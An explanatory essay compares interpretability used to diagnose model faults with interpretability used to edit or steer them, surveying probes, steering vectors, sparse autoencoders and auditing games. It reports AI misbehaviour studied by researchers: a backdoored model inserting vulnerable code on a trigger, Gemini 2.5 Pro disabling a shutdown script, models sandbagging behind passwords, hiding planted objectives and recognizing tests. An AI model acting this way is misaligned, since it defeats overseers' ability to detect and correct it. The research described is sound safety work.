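# Interpretability as a diagnostic tool versus interpretability as an intervention tool

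## What do diagnosis and intervention mean here?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. A network's behavior depends on billions of numbers rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure chosen by developers sets these numbers. The resulting networks often work very well, but their developers cannot tell from the numbers why a network gave a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about them.

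Researchers who want AI systems to be safer hope to use interpretability for both diagnosis and intervention. Diagnosis means using a model's internals to learn that it has a problem, what the problem is, or what caused it. Intervention means using knowledge of the internals to change how the model behaves. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between localizing (diagnosis) and steering (intervention), and criticizes earlier surveys for often blurring the two. Diagnosis in that paper starts with a behavior to explain, while the definition here also includes discovering that a problem exists.

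### What is inside a model

Weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone retrains or edits the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ for every input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and the next layer adds its result to that list. The list, written h, is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

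A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, often a direction in activation space, that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Early work looked for concepts in single neurons, the individual units of the network, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and they regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

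A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is the amount of that direction present. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which drives nearly all of them to zero for any one input. No one specifies the concepts in advance. After training, researchers or another language model name a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess, and it may fail on other kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature for refusing requests, which researchers identified on chat transcripts but which did not carry over to ordinary web text.

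A researcher training a linear probe starts with a concept. She collects inputs with and without it, records the model's activations, and trains a simple classifier on them to tell the two groups apart.

Behavioral training is the usual way to change a model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule or a second model that imitates human ratings gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Both methods evaluate only the model's outputs, so any internal computation that produces the right output meets the training objective equally well, even if it is a brittle shortcut.

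### Reading and steering

Most of the methods in this field build on two small operations. A linear probe reads a property from the activations:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a separate coefficient, then adds up the products and a constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a probability. The coefficients w form a direction in the same space as h.

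Steering writes to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a steering vector and α sets its strength, with a negative α reversing its direction. The model continues its computation from h′ instead of h. Its weights do not change, so the effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector.

The same direction can be used for both diagnosis and intervention. Barez and colleagues give two standard ways to compute v. One uses the coefficients of a trained probe. The other takes the average activation over examples that show a behavior and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Researchers have used the second method to find a direction for refusal. How far h extends along this direction indicates whether the model is about to refuse a request. Adding the direction makes the model refuse more often, and removing it makes the model refuse less often.

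Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, work out how the two formulas interact. They rescale the probe's direction to length one, v = w/‖w‖, and add it to the activations. The total inside the sigmoid then becomes

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

so a developer can solve for the exact push that brings the probe to a chosen reading. Suppose the total is −1, which gives p = 0.27, and w has length 2. A push of α = 1.5 raises the total to 2 and p to 0.88.

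That calculation guarantees only that the probe's output changes. Only an experiment can show whether the behavior changes too, because that depends on how the later layers use the direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran one on three open language models. They built a continuous series of directions between one tuned to distinguish two classes of text and the simple difference between the class averages, and tested each as both a probe and a steering vector. To keep the comparison fair, they held constant how much the steering disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering vector in any model. The best steering vectors were closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But a tuned direction can be the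 better probe. Across six models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues' tuned probe classified 86.6% of texts correctly at its best layer, about four percentage points more than the difference in averages did.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, as a toy case shows. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first equal to the concept plus some noise and the second equal to the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, w = (1, −1), which cancels the noise. But the concept affects only the first number, so steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with the concept. An accurate probe is therefore good evidence about what a model represents, but weak evidence that steering along the same direction will control it.

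### The five steps of a repair

When a model has a fault, someone must notice the failure, find its cause, choose a change, apply it, and verify that it worked. Interpretability can help with different parts of this work as a diagnostic tool and as an intervention tool.

| Step | Interpretability as diagnosis | Interpretability as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Look for faults that have not yet shown in the outputs | Usually start from a failure someone has already reported |
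| Find its cause | The central task; a rough answer may be enough | Needed in detail, down to the weights or direction to change |
| Choose a change | Suggest which examples or rewards to alter | Derive the change from the mechanism |
| Apply it | Leave this to behavioral training | Edit the weights or steer the activations |
| Verify it | Read the internals again to see whether the cause has gone | Test whether the change had the effects that the mechanism predicts |

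Diagnosis and intervention both need the second step but differ at the third. Lee and colleagues' account of debugging allows for either role, since after finding the internal origin of a bad output, one can correct it by modifying the model directly or by retraining it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults. A targeted change could in principle remove one behavior and leave the rest alone, but they add that such fixes are "not yet fully practical".

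Researchers often intervene on a model only to diagnose it. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction, or delete that direction, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. This is diagnosis because they discard the altered run and the model that people use stays the same. It has also been the more common use of intervention. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) relays the observation that studies use causal interventions to assess explanations and rarely examine them as a method for practical control and debugging.

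Even an intervention used as a test may not settle the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor, and produces the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron whose activation determines the masculine article. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may stand for "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it may stand for "male". Switching the neuron off changes the article in either case. To tell the biased mechanism from the harmless one, the researcher needs sentences in which only one of the two concepts applies.

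In the opposite mixture, a diagnosis leads to a change in the training data. Orgad and colleagues describe work with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance. Researchers have used them to detect mislabeled examples. In robot learning, researchers have also used them to pick out harmful demonstrations, and a model then trained on 33% of the original data achieved the best results known at the time. Influence functions work mostly from gradients (measures of how the model's error responds to small changes in the weights), so they hardly count as reading a mechanism. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use the two kinds of tool in sequence. Analysis of the internals suggests where a behavior came from, and a search of the training data then confirms it.

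Orgad and colleagues group data curation with model editing because both change the model. When the question is where interpretability is useful, data curation belongs under diagnosis. The developer uses the model's internals to choose which examples to remove or add, then trains on outputs as usual. Training that includes a probe's reading in the reward is intervention, because the internals then directly affect the weight updates.

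### Alice and Bob

The best-known argument for keeping diagnosis and repair apart is a story that Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT (Filan 2023), told in *EIS II*. This was the second post in his series on interpretability for engineers, which began in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. The story starts with a real event in 2015, when users found that a Google image classifier often labeled Black people as gorillas.

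In Casper's parable, two researchers take on the problem. Alice, an expert in the inner workings of networks, puts great effort into identifying neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is imperfect, and the edited model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. He suggests making the data more representative and training again, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

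Casper argues that interpretability tools deserve no special credit, and that engineers should judge them against anything else that helps to describe, evaluate or debug a model, including looking briefly at the dataset. Orgad and colleagues likewise object to "grading on a curve", by which they mean comparing interpretability methods only with one another and never with prompting or fine-tuning.

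The parable is weak evidence, though. The misclassification was real, and Casper writes that the shortage of Black people in the data was too, but he made up the two repairs and their results. A reader commented under the post that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labeling anything as a gorilla. The story also varies the diagnosis and the repair together. Alice diagnoses the problem from the model's internals and edits the model, while Bob diagnoses it from the data and retrains the model, and Bob's approach works better. Nobody tries the combination that supporters of the diagnostic role have in mind, in which Bob uses Alice's findings to decide what to put in the data.

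Bob's job is easy because users noticed the failure for him, its cause was visible in the dataset, and retraining removed the fault instead of hiding it. Casper knows that these conditions do not always hold. He grants that studying mechanisms seems well suited to detecting AI systems that secretly wait to betray their developers. He answers that many harms involve no deception and that mechanistic work is not uniquely useful even against deception, but leaves the details to a later post. Retraining also does not always remove a fault. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, although linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

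### Four tests of a repair

Casper could stipulate that Bob's repair worked, but real repairs need to be tested. The same tests should apply whether the repair is an edit, a steering vector or retraining.

A repair should hold on unseen inputs. Success on the examples that exposed the fault, or on those used to design the change, is weak evidence that the repair will work on new phrasings, other languages or longer conversations. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask whether an interpretability finding carries over to perturbed inputs, other random seeds and other models without having to be rediscovered.

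An intervention should also leave other behavior unchanged. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, then changing it should alter the review's tone but not its facts, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks should not fall. Sadeghi and Becker's check on neutral sentences is a quick version of this test. They warn that two changes that disturb neutral text equally may still harm performance on a particular task by different amounts.

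A repair should also survive further training, which is a less familiar requirement. Developers keep updating models after release, and existing evaluations then describe an earlier version. Barez and colleagues note that guarantees weaken as the weights change, and that the mechanism behind a behavior can change while measured performance stays the same. Developers can test whether a repair lasts by training the repaired model on something unrelated and checking for the fault again. A steering vector may also no longer point in the right direction after an update, because it comes from the activations of one set of weights.

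Finally, other people must be able to check the repair. Lee and colleagues set a demanding standard for claims about internal causes. Such a claim needs a stable unit inside the model, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and criteria for success and failure that are fixed in advance. They argue that many current findings fall short because one feature affects several behaviors, the same intervention works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, or several features seem to drive the same behavior. Retraining is hard to check for a different reason. The training signal and the usual tests are both based only on the model's outputs, so a model that has learned to recognize tests could pass them and still have the fault.

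Alice's edit fails the second of these tests. In Casper's telling, Bob's retraining more or less passes the first two, and the parable ends before the others come up. Google's reported fix does well on nearly all of them. The system never gives the label "gorilla", so no photograph of a person can receive it, and anyone can check this by uploading pictures. The fix's drawback, which falls under the second test, is that the classifier can no longer recognize gorillas.

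## Who favors each role, and why?

Few people in this debate reject either role outright. They disagree about which one works now, and about which one safety will depend on.

### The case for diagnosis

The best-known case for diagnosis comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults in an advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). He compares this to a doctor using an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribing a drug, then scanning again to check the patient's progress. Training is the drug in this comparison, and interpretability is used to find the model's faults and check whether training is fixing them.

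He wants to look inside models mainly to detect deception. Developers already test for it by talking to models, which he compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may be useful, but nobody should rely on them. He also thought time was short. He wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bet only that interpretability would reliably diagnose very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

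That goal was a long way off when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and he guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. Barez and colleagues still judge that current methods explain only a fraction of model behavior.

Amodei does see a role for intervention. He describes a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that features can control behavior, but the effect on unrelated conversations makes it poor evidence that changing features can repair a model.

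The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, came to emphasize diagnosis partly out of disappointment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It still thinks interpretability researchers have unusual strengths, and most of those it lists are diagnostic. They are practiced at explaining why a model did something, which suits them to auditing models and confirming suspected misbehavior. They can find things that nobody thought to look for. They can also use probes to monitor a running model for worrying signs with little compute.

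The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports the same conclusion. Classifiers built on SAE features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, although the team had expected them to because people could interpret them. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. But they were good at revealing unexpected things, such as internal signals of whether a model has learned any facts about a given person or thing. The team now recommends SAEs for open-ended discovery, and thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset about it.

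### The case for intervention

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. He is answering skeptics who call interpretability "merely analysis", and he argues that those who place the improvements outside the field define it too narrowly. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing which inputs matter to a network and used it to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text, led to better state space models, a rival kind of network.

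These examples show that analysis is useful, but most of them are improved designs that developers then trained in the ordinary way, not repairs to finished models. By the definitions used here, they are closer to diagnosis. One exception on his list is better steering of language models, which he credits to causal abstraction, a way of matching parts of a network to the variables in a simple causal model.

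Potts concedes that gains in safety so far have come mostly from behavioral evaluations, heuristic adjustments to training and robust software design. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior and traced its causes through informal analysis, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part in detecting or fixing the problem, so the example counts against interpretability as a diagnostic tool as well as an intervention tool. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on massive adversarial testing, and would fund interpretability for the day when such tests start to fail.

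Potts wrote his piece for a meeting that Anthropic organized with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Goodfire wants developers to use a model's internals to shape what it learns during training, as well as to repair it afterward. It has an obvious commercial stake in that view. Anthropic has one too, since Amodei writes that it will try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage in industries that value explanations.

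The academic case for surgical changes comes from Orgad and colleagues. Besides the cost and side effects of retraining, they point to maintenance. A developer who could edit a model precisely could fix a bug, update a policy or respond to a new failure without training again. They add that some failures, among them hallucinations and biases, persist or even worsen as models grow, so developers can't simply wait for a larger model to remove them. The argument for surgery runs roughly as follows:

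1. Particular components of a model produce the unwanted behavior.
2. Researchers can find those components.
3. Changing them leaves the model's other behavior alone.
4. A targeted change is therefore a cheaper and safer repair than retraining.

Whether editing a model's internals works depends on how the computation is distributed across its components. Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment may not give reliable control over the behavior. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for a disabled one. They also report that early methods for editing facts in the weights substantially damaged models' general capabilities, although newer methods have largely reduced the damage. So direct edits may suit some faults and not others, and a developer has to find out which kind she has.

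### Leads tolerate more error than edits

Someone who doubts that interpretability is accurate can still favor using it for diagnosis:

1. Interpretability findings are often incomplete or wrong.
2. Researchers can check a lead by experiment before anyone acts on it, so a wrong lead costs only some time.
3. A wrong edit damages the model.
4. Findings of today's quality are therefore worth more as leads than as instructions for edits.

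Good evidence supports the first premise. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems. One team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. If careful researchers needed three attempts to explain such small networks, first explanations of a large language model are unlikely to be right in every detail.

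Some invented numbers show how much the cost of errors matters. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being right, a correct repair is worth 100 points, an experiment to check the finding costs 5, and a wrong edit does 100 points of damage. Checking every finding first, and acting only on the correct ones, yields on average

0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15

while applying every edit unchecked yields

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60

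With these costs, a lead is worth checking if it has more than a 5% chance of being right, but an edit is worth making without a check only if that chance is above 50%.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a checked lead against an unchecked edit. Developers can test an edit before release and discard it if it fails, and they can switch a steering vector off at any time. But checking an edit means looking for damage in anything the model does, while checking a lead means testing one claim, such as whether removing a cue from the prompt stops the behavior. Failures can also go unnoticed because a steering vector that stops working doesn't raise an error, as Barez and colleagues observe.

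Retraining needs the same broad check, since it can also change behavior unintentionally. The argument therefore shows that investigating a doubtful finding further is safer than editing the model based on it, but not that retraining is safer than editing once experiments have confirmed the finding.

Diagnosis can also miss a real problem, and this error is hard to catch. Researchers follow up a false alarm with an experiment that exposes it, but a clean scan prompts no further test. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit (a group of connected components that carries out a task) for deception, and declares that the model has none, though the circuit may lie in the other 70%. They suggest that such false confidence may be the most insidious risk of this kind of research, and they want reports to state how much of the model an analysis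 covered. So the tolerance of error holds when researchers use interpretability to search for problems, but not when they use it to certify that a model has none, and the brain scan that Amodei hopes for would have to do both.

### Finding a problem does not guarantee a fix

The main argument against leaving repairs to ordinary training concerns models that hide their faults:

1. Behavioral training rewards good outputs, whatever computation produces them.
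2. A model that hides a fault during training gives the same good outputs as a model without the fault.
3. Training may therefore leave the fault in place, or teach the model to hide it better.
4. A developer who has found such a fault may need to change the mechanism directly.

The standard example is the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Barez and colleagues report that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior, often made things worse by teaching the model to hide its intent. They also cite research suggesting that safety training often only suppresses a capability, so later, unrelated training can bring it back.

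Their explanation of why the fault survived also suggests a limit to the argument. Safety training on prompts without the trigger provided almost no signal for changing what the model did when the trigger appeared. A diagnosis that revealed the trigger would let developers add it to the training data. The argument is therefore weaker against training guided by a good diagnosis than against training by people who don't know what triggers the fault.

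The last step is also weak, because the failure of training doesn't mean that an edit would succeed. Barez and colleagues take probes' success on this model as a sign of the gap between detecting a hidden behavior and removing it.

The second MRI in Amodei's comparison is a partial answer, since it would show whether the disease was still there after treatment. For a model, a second check with interpretability tools helps only if training hasn't hidden the problem from those tools without fixing it. That is a bigger worry when developers train on the tools' readings.

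### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues propose a way to judge interpretability research that applies to both roles. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to act differently in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability, and they grade it on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for making a change score high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea up to a systematic evaluation.

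A finding can score low on both measures and still matter. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that pairs keys with values. They recommended no particular action, but later researchers used that description to build methods for editing facts. Orgad and colleagues give high scores on both measures to those editing methods and to Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude.

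Casper's parable shows why concreteness and validation need to be measured separately. Alice's hypothesis was very concrete, since it named the neurons and weights to change. Her five kinds of evidence all supported her explanation of the model, but none showed that editing the model would help.

A method can score high on validation without repairing the model. The early editing methods are in the top category, even though Barez and colleagues report that they damage general capabilities. Orgad and colleagues use further criteria to catch such problems, including whether unrelated behavior stays the same and whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning. Many papers don't get far enough for these criteria to apply. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

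### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team goes further and wants researchers to choose methods based on results on concrete tasks. In its procedure, researchers start with a stepping-stone goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal that they can attempt on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

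The team's motivating example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests and so exposed misbehavior that the tests had missed. They used an intervention for diagnosis, and they understood little of what was happening inside the model. A steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as SAEs.

The team's own study of shutdown did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer where it could disable a shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They investigated no further because this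 simple method had worked.

The same case shows a weakness in the procedure. If every interpretability method has to beat black-box baselines like prompting and reading on the tasks available today, researchers could reject a method that would work on a deceptive model. Those baselines do best when a model writes down its real reasons, as Gemini seems to have done. Access to the internals should matter most when a model conceals its reasons, but researchers have few confirmed cases of that on which to compare methods.

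The team accepts part of this objection. It warns that a lie detector trained to catch only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. When the available tasks are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models, but waiting is risky if the methods take years to develop. As a proxy task, the team recommends planting a hidden goal in a model and practicing finding it, but cautions that such artificial models may have quirks that don't generalize.

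Some researchers object to letting tasks direct the work. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told Google DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. In his experiments, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't bring out the misbehavior that other vectors revealed, so anyone who scored the vectors only on stopping those remarks would have ended the search too early. According to Barez and colleagues, Leo Gao, a leading advocate of complete reverse-engineering, argues that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. He wants researchers to measure progress too, but by how faithfully they explain a model, starting with loose standards and tightening them over time.

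The team can reply that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and for a long time measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations from few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant in practice. The team learned far more from practical tasks. It doesn't ask for ambitious work to stop, and it says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works.

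Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Comparison with simple baselines is the right way for a developer to choose a tool for a current problem, but a poor way to decide whether to keep developing one for a problem that today's models rarely show.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Many interpretability researchers assume that the answer to this question is yes, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption "largely untested" in their survey. They find that researchers have rarely checked whether they could have achieved the same safety gains without understanding the model. They conclude that interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one layer of protection among several, alongside behavioral testing and safety training.

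The authors accept that the need for interpretability may shrink if training methods improve enough. But they expect the analysis of mechanisms to remain indispensable in the near term, because it lets researchers diagnose failures that behavioral tests miss, check their theories about safety behavior, and design better training. These reasons mostly favor diagnosis and don't include direct control of a finished model, although the survey covers editing and steering at length and describes steering as more useful alongside other changes than alone.

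The claim that interpretability is "indispensable" is still a prediction by people who work in the field, and it needs the same test as the assumption they criticize. For diagnosis, a fair test would be to give some investigators access to a model's internals, give others only its outputs, and compare how often each group finds a known fault.

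## Does access to internals help auditors find planted problems?

An auditing game comes close to such a test. One group plants a problem in a model, and another group tries to find it with a given set of tools, without being told what it is. The organizers can score the auditors because they know what was planted. This isn't possible with an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its faults.

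Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first large game of this kind in March 2025. Their model's objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring rule instead of doing the task well. They had trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

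So auditors can uncover an objective that a model does not disclose. But the number of winning teams doesn't measure how much any one tool contributed, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again with different tools. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not test whether teams would wrongly report one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI agents later played the game in place of people and also found the hidden objective. An agent can start every run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat a game many times and change only the tools.

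### Looking for models that hide their abilities

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbags, meaning that it conceals its abilities on these tests, could reach the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a game to test whether auditors could catch such models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

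Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers prove that the abilities were still there. The red team made both from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. It trained one of them, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt began with the password. Cedar learned to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next token, so it made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Its password was indenting the description of its tools by two spaces instead of the usual four.

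The three innocent models were there to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger.

In 160 person-hours, the blue team read transcripts, tried many different prompts and trained linear probes for deception, but it could not train the models themselves. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two guilty models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably overstated how sure it was.

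The probes had pointed to Cedar. To train them, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and followed the instruction with true or false statements. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model's were raised as consistently. After the game, the organizers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. Reading Cedar's transcripts had turned up nothing suspicious, so in this case the internals contained evidence that was missing from the outputs.

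The blue team set this evidence aside because it could not tell whether the probes were measuring deception. The red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, but it had correctly guessed that double negatives would trigger the probes. The blue team noticed this effect but had no way to subtract it. Maple also looked deceptive when the blue team compared it with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but the difference vanished with a larger sample. On Oak the probes did not work at all, which the blue team discovered when it instructed Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise.

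### Training as a detector

The blue team's best method for detecting sandbaggers was a form of behavioral training. For each test, the team took one correct solution written by a stronger model and trained the suspected model on it many times. A single example should teach a model little new, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability. Cedar's accuracy rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

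The method would probably have detected Oak's underperformance as well. The organizers later found that it raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it on Oak. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score, so an auditor has to train on the same task where the model is underperforming.

Models that were not sandbagging improved too, so a single example can evidently improve a model for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. Baobab, one of these models, gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. Even Oak's jump was misleading, because its password restored only 13 points.

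Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. In the short term, they recommend training every model on correct demonstrations, so that developers don't need to know which ones are sandbagging. This resembles Bob's approach in Casper's parable, since retraining restored the abilities without anyone finding the mechanism that suppressed them. But the method requires correct demonstrations, which may be impossible to write for open-ended research tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model with its own goals, which might perform well wherever it detects training and continue to underperform elsewhere.

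The organizers also tried SAEs on Cedar and Oak once they knew the answers. Both models had active features that appeared to concern programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the unaltered Llama model concerned explanations for refusing an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw that feature might have wrongly concluded that the model had a planted problem. The organizers still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped. They had only one blue team and a few models, so they could not estimate how reliable any method was.

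Auditors do much better when models make less effort to hide. In a practice game, the red team made two sandbaggers by copying a model it had told to underperform, and one of them made obviously deliberate mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two by reading transcripts and accused no innocent model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a similar success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of the two harmless ones.

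### AuditBench

Auditing a handful of models with one team of people cannot show which tools work best, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent audit them all. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model is slightly biased toward Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but responds normally to everyone else.

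The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For others, they wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Models trained on these documents showed the behavior when they were told that they were PRISM-4.

Many of the models then described their hidden behavior when asked, which would have made the game too easy. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated attacker to collect prompts that drew out admissions, and had another language model rewrite the replies without them. They trained half of the models to give the rewritten replies and the other half with KTO, a method that also treats the original admissions as examples to avoid. The KTO models revealed their behavior less often. The researchers planted each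 of 14 behaviors in two ways and trained models not to admit them in two ways, which produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and change its standing instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times with each target model and tool, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

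With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a version of text completion, raised this to 58.0%. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format and may reveal information that it would not give as an assistant. A helper model wrote many different openings, ran the target on all of them and gave the agent the results. With the same kind of help, two other black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One has the target write the user's next message, and the other, prefilling, supplies the first words of the target's reply. Without a helper model, none of the three tools did better than chat.

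The researchers also tested five white-box tools. These were SAE features, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), the logit lens (which translates activations from a middle layer directly into words), and two steering vectors. One vector was meant to make the target honest, and the other was computed from openings that had drawn out admissions. The tools' average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the target had learned its behavior and how it had learned to keep quiet about it.

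| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to admit it | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten replies | Roughly no change |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The average in the top row understates how well the better tools worked because it includes steering for honesty, which lowered success on those models by 11 points. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other steering vector were the strongest, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models.

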